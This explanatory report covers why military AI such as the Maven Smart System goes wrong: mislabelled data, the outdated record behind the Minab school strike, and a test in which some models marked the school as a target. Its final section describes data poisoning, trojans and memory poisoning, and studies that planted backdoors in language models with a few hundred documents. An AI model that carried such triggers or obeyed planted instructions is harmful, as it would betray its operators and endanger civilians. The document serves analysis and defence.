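# How Bad Data, Outdated Models and Insiders Make Military AI Untrustworthy

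## How a military AI reaches a recommendation, and what trusting it means

Armed forces use machine learning because their drones and satellites collect far more data than their analysts can look at. Machine learning software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It marks vehicles in images, warns of threats, proposes routes and targets, and summarises intelligence reports. Its output is a recommendation for a person to act on, such as a label on an image, a proposed target or a ranked list.

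A military AI system can pass its developers' tests before use and still go wrong afterwards, because its data is incorrect or somebody has corrupted it, because the world no longer resembles its training examples, or because someone with authorised access has tampered with the system. These faults enter at different steps between the sensor and the decision, so this section describes those steps first.

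### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has used Department of War as a secondary title since 2025). It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the project from the platform. The project has other lines of work, including automatic target recognition, and the platform shows users the results. Most people call the platform "Maven".

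Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. A senior Pentagon research official counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, in October. NATO bought a version in 2025.

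Maven combines drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals, maps and written intelligence. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts put the number considerably higher now. Terrill cites officials who say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* also lists troop records and supply status among Maven's inputs.

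Maven uses all this to propose labels for objects in images and, for a chosen target, to rank the aircraft or weapons that could strike it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added later. CSIS says their two main jobs are to let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and to pick out patterns across thousands of image detections. Military Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, tasks that the CSIS account does not mention. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar said the replacements come from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron that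 customers can run on their own machines.

### One recommendation, from sensor to decision

Take a single recommendation: a box around a mobile missile launcher in a satellite image, with a list of aircraft that could strike it.

Long before that image exists, sensors collect pictures and people record what each one shows. This labelling is slow. Whitty (2022), a Marine Corps officer, notes in *The Battle with Data*, an introduction for military readers, that there are thousands or even millions of labelled pictures of birds and stop signs, while labelled data from military sensors is often scarce.

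During training, the next step, the model assigns a class to each picture. The training program compares that class with the human label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The program measures error only against the labels, so if an annotator marked a launcher as a truck, training pushes the model towards "truck". Whitty adds that too many similar examples can also do harm, because the model then fits them closely and misclassifies new ones.

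Developers then test the model on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Maven also went through the Scarlet Dragon field exercises, in which soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked with developers in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. The exercises progressed from simple simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

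*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses "development" to mean designing, building and testing a system, and "fielding" to mean deploying, monitoring and sustaining it. A model is tested during development but makes its recommendations during fielding, which may be months or years later. Usually, the deployed model keeps the patterns it had when it was tested until someone retrains it.

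When the satellite passes over, a computer-vision model finds and classifies objects in the image, and the detections appear to the whole staff in real time as a layer in Maven. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes this sequence for the same corps and includes missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships among the classes the software can detect. In live video, a yellow box marks the possible target. Analysts remain responsible for checking the label.

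Before a box in an image can become a target, someone has to connect it with what the force has on file about what stands at that location, which civilians live nearby, where friendly units are and which aircraft are available. Maven brings much of this into the same interface, then proposes and ranks the options for a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

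The request goes up the chain of command for approval. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the media in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage. It is less clear how long they have to make it. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a claim by Palantir's Sankar that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike. The figure comes from a supplier, and the checks on each target may well happen earlier and elsewhere, but a planner working at that speed has to accept most of the preceding steps without checking them.

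### Training data and reference data

Two kinds of data went into the launcher recommendation. Training data consists of the examples the model learned from before anyone used it, here the labelled pictures. Reference data consists of the records the system looks up while in use, here the target database, the maps and the files on units and civilians.

Errors in reference records usually affect fewer recommendations, and are easier to find, than errors in training data. A wrong reference record affects the recommendations that draw on it, usually those about one place or one unit. It can still be lethal. Preliminary findings on the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, point to outdated intelligence records. An investigator can open such a record and see that it is wrong. A batch of wrong labels in the training data can affect every later image of that kind of object, anywhere,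 and an investigator will find no entry for those labels in the finished model, because training has spread their influence over a very large number of internal values.

Once a clerk corrects a reference record, the next lookup returns the right answer. Retraining the image model would not have fixed that error. When a developer corrects the training labels, however, the model in service does not change until someone retrains it, tests it again and installs the new version.

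The distinction between training data and reference data is somewhat less clear with language models. Their training data includes web text, books and code, and Maven also lets users upload documents as reference data for such a model to work on. A wrong answer about an enemy unit may therefore come from the model's training or from a file an analyst uploaded this morning, and the wording of the answer will not necessarily show which.

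### Accuracy and its two errors

Developers report test results as counts. In an invented example, a detector processes pictures of 1,000 vehicles, made up of 100 launchers and 900 ordinary trucks.

| What is really there | Detector marks a launcher | Detector marks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | 80 correct | 20 missed detections |
| 900 trucks | 45 false alarms | 855 correct |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here (80 + 855) out of 1,000, or 93.5%. A missed detection is a launcher the detector fails to mark, which happened with 20 out of 100 launchers, or 20%. A false alarm is a mark on something that is not a launcher, which happened in 45 out of 900 cases, or 5%. A missed launcher may fire on friendly forces, and a false alarm may lead to a missile strike on a truck driver.

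Accuracy alone hides much of this. A detector that never marked anything would still be 90% accurate on the same vehicles. The person at the screen also needs to know how many of the boxes are wrong, which none of these rates shows directly. Here, 45 of the 125 boxes are wrong, or 36%.

That share depends as much on how common launchers are in the area as on the detector. If the same detector, with the same two error rates, is used in an area with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it marks 16 launchers and 49 trucks, so about three in four boxes are wrong. Yet its accuracy rises to 94.7%, because it classifies trucks correctly more often than launchers and trucks make up more of the vehicles.

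Military Times reports that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These percentages do not separate missed detections from false alarms, and published figures for Maven rarely do. The 2024 data is also old for this field. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since its 2023–2024 exercises, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

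Many detectors also attach a confidence score to each label, and this score can differ widely from the detector's accuracy. According to Military Times, an Air Force general told Defense One that an experimental targeting model in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence was 90%. A user who read that score as the probability of being right would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy.

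The table also covers only the labelling step. A detector can correctly label a building, but the recommendation can still be wrong because the file on that building is ten years old.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Users trust a system to the extent that they act on its recommendations without checking them independently. A system is trustworthy when its users have good grounds to believe that it is still as reliable as it was in testing. Trust is calibrated when users rely on the system only as much as its current reliability justifies, and no less.

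A system can be trustworthy in this sense without a high score. The detector in the table misses one launcher in five, but it can still be trustworthy if the staff know that rate and have reason to think it is current. They can then keep a second sensor on the areas that matter. A score of 98% from a test two years ago is much less useful to them if they do not know what has happened to the model or its surroundings since.

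Whitty makes a similar point by comparing AI systems to pilots, who must stay qualified on their aircraft. He wants the military to track whether an AI system is still current, as it does with pilots. The same idea appears in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), which puts "robust and trustworthy learning" next to the task of quantifying how durable the learning is.

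People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. Suppose a headquarters has used a detector every day for a year, and its staff no longer open the original images. The detector was last tested in a desert, and the unit has since moved to a forested region. The staff trust the detector, perhaps partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But they have no good grounds for believing that the desert score applies in a forest. The detector may still do well there, in which case they have been lucky.

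At a second hypothetical headquarters, engineers tested the same detector last week on imagery from their own sector and found the error rates the developers had promised. They also have a complete record of who has changed the model and its data. But the analysts remember an embarrassing false alarm from an earlier version, so they check every image by hand. The system is trustworthy, but because the analysts don't trust it, they lose hours and probably run out of time to find some launchers.

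Calibration can also fail without any change in the user. If a detector's miss rate doubles overnight, staff whose trust was well calibrated will trust it too much if they keep relying on it as before. The replacement of Claude in Maven raises a version of this problem, because tests of the old language model are weak evidence about its successors, even if a user notices no difference on the screen.

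### Where each failure enters

When the data is at fault, the error enters at collection, labelling or lookup. The cause may be a mistake, neglect or an attack. Data poisoning, for instance, is an attack that alters training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It takes effect during training, well before the system is used, whereas a false entry in a target database takes effect only when the system looks it up.

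A model can stop fitting the world after it has been tested, even if every label is right and every record is up to date. The enemy may repaint its launchers, the season may change, or the unit may move, so that the patterns in the model no longer match what the sensors deliver. Such change over time, in the inputs or in what they mean, is called drift, and a model that no longer fits because of it is outdated. An old record in the target database is a different fault, incorrect reference data, and a model can be outdated even when its records are current.

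An insider is someone with authorised access who does harm through it, on purpose or by mistake. This can happen at any step that allows changes. Annotators write labels, developers alter models, administrators edit the target database, and ordinary users upload documents. Probasco notes that Maven can restrict data by a user's role and clearance, which limits what any one account can reach. But Maven now has over 100,000 accounts, and at least 21 companies helped build the 18th Airborne Corps' version. Insiders often do harm through data, so this source of failure overlaps with bad data. An annotator who mislabels launchers on purpose leaves the same wrong labels as one who does it because they are tired. Correcting the labels fixes the data in both cases, but it leaves the saboteur with a working account.

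## Incorrect and out-of-date data

A military AI system's data can be wrong even if nobody has attacked the system. Annotators misread pictures, sensors record false positions, and files aren't updated when a building's use changes. Wrong labels affect both the model and the test used to evaluate it. An outdated file affects anyone who consults it, as it did the people planning a missile strike in Minab.

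### Wrong labels and faulty sensors

A few wrong labels do little harm to training if they are random. If annotators mark one launcher in twenty as a truck, in no particular pattern, the other nineteen still push the model towards "launcher". Consistent mistakes do more harm. If annotators mark every launcher under camouflage netting as a truck, the model has no correct examples of netted launchers and learns to call them trucks.

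Training data can also be wrong even when every label is correct. Military Times reports that Daniel Simpson, the general who disclosed how overconfident the Air Force's experimental targeting model was, blamed "the wrong training data" rather than the algorithm. That may mean bad labels, or correctly labelled pictures that did not resemble real conditions.

Wrong labels spoil the test too, because developers score a model against labels that people wrote. Take a test with two possible answers, launcher and truck. Let a be the detector's true accuracy, and e the share of test labels that are wrong, at random. The detector's answer counts as correct in two cases. Either the answer and the label are both right, with probability a(1 − e), or they are both wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, since with only two classes two wrong answers must agree. So:

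measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a detector is 95% accurate but 5% of its test labels are wrong, developers will measure its accuracy as 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, or 90.5%. The detector will seem to make almost twice as many errors as it does.

If someone has estimated e, for instance by carefully relabelling a sample, the developers can calculate true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), which returns the original 95%. By the same formula, even a perfect detector would score only 95% on this test, so a score of 97% on a large test would probably mean that the detector had learned the annotators' mistakes.

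Random label errors distort the figures for rare objects most. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong in the earlier example of 100 launchers and 900 trucks, five launchers are labeled "truck" and 45 trucks are labeled "launcher". The data then shows 140 launchers, 45 of which are really trucks. A perfect detector would identify those 45 as trucks, so a commander would see a miss rate of 32% (45 of 140) when the true rate is zero.

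Labelling errors that follow a pattern can also raise the score. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers under netting, and the annotators have labelled all of them as trucks. The model learned from the same team's labels, so it makes the same mistake. If it correctly identifies 900 of the other 950 vehicles, its true accuracy is 90%, but it scores 95% because its 50 wrong answers match the labels. This is probably the more dangerous case, because people rarely investigate a good score.

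A faulty sensor can make data wrong even when every label is right. If a drone flies at 50 metres per second and its clock is off by half a second, the position stored with each picture is off by 25 metres. The model may label the picture's contents correctly, but the stored position can put them at the wrong building. If the same faulty camera took both the training and the test pictures, the model may have learned the fault, and its score may drop once the camera is repaired. Relabelling fixes neither problem, so someone has to check the sensor against a known reference, such as a surveyed point on the ground.

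### The school in Minab and its record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

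The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the Iranian military. The New York Times used satellite images to date the fence between the school and the base to 2013–2016 (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, also run in the Oman Observer, 2026). The watchtowers near the building were gone. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Reuters found that it also had a website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, reprinted in The Business Standard).

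The US military's record of the site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, oversees the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Specialist analysts designate a building as a possible target years in advance. Nobody necessarily looks at the entry again until a commander considers a strike, a former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a repost of a Guardian article.

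In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and made a note of it with a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Nobody updated the building's entry after other reviews either. The Los Angeles Times found at least two intelligence databases that the military had never connected to the target database.

MIDB's planned successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate much of the work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. MARS might not have saved the school even if it had been on time, because moving an entry to a new database does not update it. Straight Arrow News reports that the old intelligence on Iranian targets came from both MIDB and MARS.

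The data the DIA passed to US Central Command still coded the school as a military target. Officers there used it to create the strike coordinates, people briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times. If DIA data is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite pictures of possible targets. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so, or whether the DIA had better information somewhere.

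### Warnings and a short schedule

Central Command's planners were apparently warned about the age of their records. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts a July CNN report that the platform for developing targets contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. A site with such an alert could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, according to a Greek version of the story, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026). Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved some strikes on such sites, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

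Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. Analysts could not update every record in time, so they reportedly began with mobile and high-threat sites and left fixed ones for later. That order makes sense for tracking where targets are, since a launcher can move overnight, but it delays the discovery that a building has changed use, as this one had.

Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to Bloomberg's reconstruction of the Pentagon investigation, summarised by The New Indian Express. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that in earlier conflicts staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and assessing whether each one fitted the operation's objectives,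 but that with Maven they condensed much of that work into minutes.

Some Central Command staff thought that Maven was also checking the intelligence and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent information, officials told Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times. Intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also reviewed the target. Investigators found that confidence in its military classification stayed high at every stage.

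This high confidence is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of commanders overriding warnings, but both could be true. An alert about a record's age gives an officer no reason to think that this particular building has become a school, and if many other records carried the same alert, it may have seemed like a formality. Or the two groups of anonymous sources may disagree about what happened.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might also have questioned the classification. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) explains that these teams help commanders make sure that targets are military sites and help draw up no-strike lists that include schools. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from it reviewed the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources.

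### Who or what was to blame

Palantir told Bloomberg that nobody had shown that its software had failed, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding weaknesses in it, Hindustan Times reports. That is a fair description of who kept the records, since the entry came from the DIA's side and Palantir had no part in deciding what the building was. But if staff believed that Maven would catch out-of-date entries, it matters where they got that idea, and this is still unclear.

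After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools have already found some anomalies. So such a check was feasible, although that does not prove that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were at fault because people had curated the stale data in Maven, Military Times reports. Officials who spoke to the New York Times in March also thought human error was more likely than a failure of new technology. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely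 find people to fill the jobs.

Long before Maven, during the 1999 Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

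Belgrade shows that a stale record can kill people without any AI, but AI may still have made a difference in Minab. The officials who blamed human error spoke within weeks of the strike, while Bloomberg's September account of the investigation lists over-reliance on AI alongside old imagery and flawed intelligence. If the reporting is right, people made the errors that mattered most: nobody moved the 2019 note into the database, and commanders overrode the alerts. But they were working at a pace that Maven made possible, and some seem to have relied on Maven for checks it did not perform.

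### Established facts and anonymous accounts

Most of what is known about the decisions behind the strike comes from anonymous officials, but the evidence from outside the Pentagon is firmer. Satellite images show the fence, the entrances and the play areas. Weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which only the US uses in the war. Airwars notes that, as of June, the US had not formally admitted causing the deaths but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

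There is good evidence that old target data contributed, although the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed it. Officials told this to the New York Times, the Washington Post in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and The Intercept (2026), though some of them may have spoken to more than one outlet. The Los Angeles Times, CNN and Bloomberg report that an observation about the changed site never reached the target database. The claim that alerts were overridden comes from CNN's three sources, and the claim about reliance on Maven comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

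It is not established that Maven, or any model inside it, proposed the school as a target. The building may have been on the target list for years before anyone used Maven to prioritize the list. The anonymous blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, considers this more likely, but is assuming it rather than reporting it. Accounts of Claude's role also differ. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times says it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

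The Pentagon's report might settle these questions. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a version of the findings in April to the command, which has held on to them since. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full review of imagery and intelligence that the DIA almost always carries out after a noteworthy strike. A US official told him that the independent investigation replaced that review and was taking longer because the failures went back years.

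In October, Bloomberg's sources said Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The requirement would help little while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished, as it still did in November, according to Știrile ProTV. The Pentagon appears not to have released the report by early December.

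Outside bodies have drawn legal conclusions without it. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### A stale record is not an outdated model

According to these accounts, the fault in Minab was in the reference data, not in a model outdated by drift. Even if Central Command had retrained every image model in Maven on the latest pictures of bases and schools a week before the war, the database would still have listed the building as military.

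Whether an image model could have contradicted the record depends on what the model was built to find. Detectors like those of the 18th Airborne Corps mark military objects such as launchers, radars and ships. A good detector of that kind marks nothing on a picture of a school, but it also marks nothing on a picture of a naval headquarters with no equipment outside, so a planner could not have told the two apart by the lack of marks. Telling them apart would require a model that can judge what a building is for.

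### The Vals test

Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tried something close to this in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The researchers gave general-purpose AI models public satellite pictures of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall clearly separates the school from the base. They asked the models to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, and in some trials limited them to three targets. They counted a trial as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

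Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), more often than any other model. OpenAI's models never marked it in the ordinary satellite questions, but they did in 28% to 41% of trials when Vals described the task differently, so even their good result depended on the wording. The satellite image of Minab would have been the same however a planner phrased the question.

The result suggests that fresher data alone would not be enough. The models had pictures far newer than the seven-year-old imagery that planners reportedly used, yet one model's most frequent answer was still wrong. A current picture can show the wall, the separate entrances and the playground, but a person or model still has to work out from them that the building no longer belongs to the base.

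However, the test covered only one site, and with 32 trials, the true rate behind the 69% could reasonably be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. A model that drew one large box around the whole compound would have marked the school without judging it separately. Asking a model for military targets also encourages it to name some. Vals did not test Maven, where a model works with many other sources. The simulations do not show that any of the tested models played a part in the real strike.

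Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the uses in Vals's examples broke its rules. Its spokesperson added that "today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In Minab, however, people made the final decision, and they also had the wrong information.

According to IBTimes UK, the models in the test worked from pictures, so the test did not cover updated database records. A record that read "elementary school, verified 2025" would not have required the models to interpret walls and playgrounds. New imagery alone may not be enough, but updating a record can be when the new data states the fact that matters.

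### What would have caught the error

A database can store the date when someone last verified an entry and block its use after a set period. In Minab, a weaker version of this was apparently in place, which let senior officers approve old records anyway. A strict block would have kept the school off the target list until someone looked at it again. It would also have removed much of the first day's list, since so many records were over ten years old, and commanders would have pressed hard for exceptions. The date also has to reflect a real check of the building's use. People had reviewed this building several times without updating the entry, and if each review had reset the date, the record would have looked current.

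Of the remedies, linking the databases could have worked earliest. If the analyst's tool had been connected to MIDB, the 2019 observation could have reached the target entry almost seven years before the strike. But adding a note to a long file might not have been enough for planners with only minutes to review it. The note would need to suspend the entry as a target until someone had resolved the contradiction. Linking also requires matching records of the same building across both systems, which is harder if one record covers an entire compound.

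**Automatic checks against public sources.** Software could compare each target's coordinates with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to an analyst, as some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times. The school had a website, and its play area was visible on Google Earth, according to the Washington Post. A search by position would have had a good chance of finding the school, though a search for the naval base's name probably would not have. Public maps have gaps, and an enemy could add a false school to protect a real base, so a conflict should lead to a review rather than automatic removal from the target list. The Vals result is a reason to have the software check how a place is listed before asking a model to judge it from a picture.

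Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under current US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Mandatory vetting would have caught the error if the analysts had started from a recent picture and asked what the building was, but if they had started from the database entry and looked for reasons to doubt it, they might well have accepted it as everyone else did.

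Vetting also takes time. If one check took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 50 hours for each of ten analysts. If an automatic check first picked out 50 doubtful sites, analysts could check those in 25 hours. But the automatic check would miss a civilian site that no public source lists, and no analyst would then review it.

**Label audits.** In an audit, independent annotators relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. This gives developers an estimate of e for the formula above and may expose a mistake that one team makes consistently. The same method works on a target database, but it would probably have missed the school, because an audit of 100 records out of 1,000 has a 10% chance of including any particular one. An audit is much better at showing that the whole database is in poor condition. If 5% of the records were wrong, a random sample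 of 100 would contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A commander who learned of such errors before the war would have had a reason to take the alerts seriously.

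## Deliberately corrupted data

Label audits work because ordinary mistakes are common, but an attacker may need to make very few changes. If someone has altered 250 pictures in a collection of a million, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of containing at least one of them, and an annotator who found it would probably assume a colleague had made a mistake.

Data poisoning is an attack that deliberately corrupts training data. The attacker can be a supplier of pictures, a stranger who edits a public web page, or a member of staff with access to the training files. The training program processes the altered examples like any others.

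### Three aims of poisoning

The crudest attack aims to make the model worse at everything. An attacker who swaps labels between launchers and trucks gives the training program contradictory examples, so the model becomes less accurate at recognising both. Scattered label errors do little harm, so the attacker has to change many labels. The developers' tests would also reveal the drop in accuracy, if the test labels are correct. The attack could still delay a programme or persuade an army to abandon it.

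Another attacker may want one particular error, such as the detector mistaking a new type of launcher for a fuel truck. The poisoned examples then all resemble that launcher, so training shifts the boundary between the two classes near those examples and leaves it roughly unchanged elsewhere. The enemy doesn't have to alter the launcher afterwards, because the model already misclassifies it. The poisoned examples need not look wrong. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attack called Poison Frogs, in which no single training picture looked suspicious. Independent annotators relabelling those pictures would have confirmed the labels.

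A backdoor, often called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer. The trigger predicts that answer better than anything else in those pictures, so the model learns to respond to it. The model still learns its normal task from thousands of untouched pictures. In BadNets, the first attack of this kind on image classifiers, a simple visual mark made a model mislabel a stop sign. On a battlefield, the mark might be a shape painted on a vehicle's roof, and anyone who knew the shape could choose when the detector failed.

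### Decoys and false records

An army can fool a detector without touching its training data. A well-trained detector will mark an inflatable launcher because it looks like a real one. Researchers can also compute patterns, called adversarial examples, that cause a well-trained model to make mistakes. Neither method changes the model its developers tested. Retraining the detector on verified pictures would not expose the inflatable, since accurate pictures of launchers taught it to mark objects that look like them. A thermal or radar image might reveal the decoy.

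Falsifying reference data, such as a target database or a document that a language model looks up, also leaves the model itself unchanged. Reese and colleagues describe research attacks in which an ordinary user planted false records in an AI system's long-term memory just by interacting with it. In another attack, the attacker hid instructions in configuration files, using characters invisible to human readers. Researchers often call such attacks "memory poisoning" or "knowledge poisoning", but repairing the damage requires only deleting the false record, not retraining the model.

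The same corrupted web page can affect AI models both when a developer collects it for training and when a model reads it during a search. Taking the page down ends only the second effect, and only if the system hasn't saved a copy.

### Why accuracy scores miss a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in 1 input in 10,000 and makes the detector fail every time. The detector's accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, for example from 93.50% to 93.49%. On a test of 10,000 pictures, random variation in which pictures are included typically moves a score of that size by about 0.25 points, 25 times as much. Even with a million pictures, this variation would typically move the score more than the backdoor does.

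A real attack could be harder to detect than this example, because an attacker would try to choose a trigger that the test set doesn't contain. The backdoor then need not lower the test score at all. But the miss rate for vehicles that carry the mark is still 100%, and these are the vehicles the enemy most wants to hide. Testers could easily measure that rate if they had pictures containing the trigger, but to make such pictures they would have to know what the trigger is.

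### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, often around 0.1%. For a language model that learns from hundreds of billions of words, that share is hundreds of millions of words, so the largest models seemed fairly safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

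The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

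The researchers chose to plant a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, partly because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack worked on that model even though it had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

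"Near-constant" best fits the results for 500 documents. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240, and the two largest with rises of roughly 400 to 500. So if there was a difference, the small model was harder to poison. One possible explanation, which the researchers had in advance, is that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. In the fine-tuning tests, they taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The fine-tuning result may be more relevant to armed forces, which can adapt a commercial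 model far more easily than train one.

Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The models it sells are presumably much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them. The study covers text models, so it gives no number for a detector that learns from a closed set of drone pictures.

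*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), a follow-up, tests whether planted behaviour survives later training. It plants a harmful command in models that write computer commands, then measures how often the attack succeeds after pretraining and after each of three later training stages. With one of the two kinds of poison, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.1% of the time after pretraining, 16.2% after the next stage and 12.5% after the last, where the reported range was 1.9% to 22.4%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, ended at 1.3%.

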